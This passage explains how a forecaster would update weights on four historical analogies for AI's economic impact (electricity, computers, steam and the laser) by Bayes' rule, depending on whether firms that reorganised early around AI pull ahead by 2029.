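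The forecaster should update the weights as evidence arrives, using Alexander's question. For example, by the end of 2029, firms that reorganised early around AI may have pulled ahead of similar firms that did not. The forecaster might give this an 80 percent chance if AI resembles electricity or computers, 30 percent if it resembles steam and 10 percent if it resembles the laser. If researchers then observe it, the forecaster multiplies each weight by the matching chance and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Equal weights become 40 percent each for electricity and computers, 15 for steam and 5 for the laser, and the range rises to between 0.3 and 1.2 points. If researchers look and do not find it, the equal weights instead become 10, 10, 35 and 45 percent, and the range falls to between 0.1 and 0.4 points.
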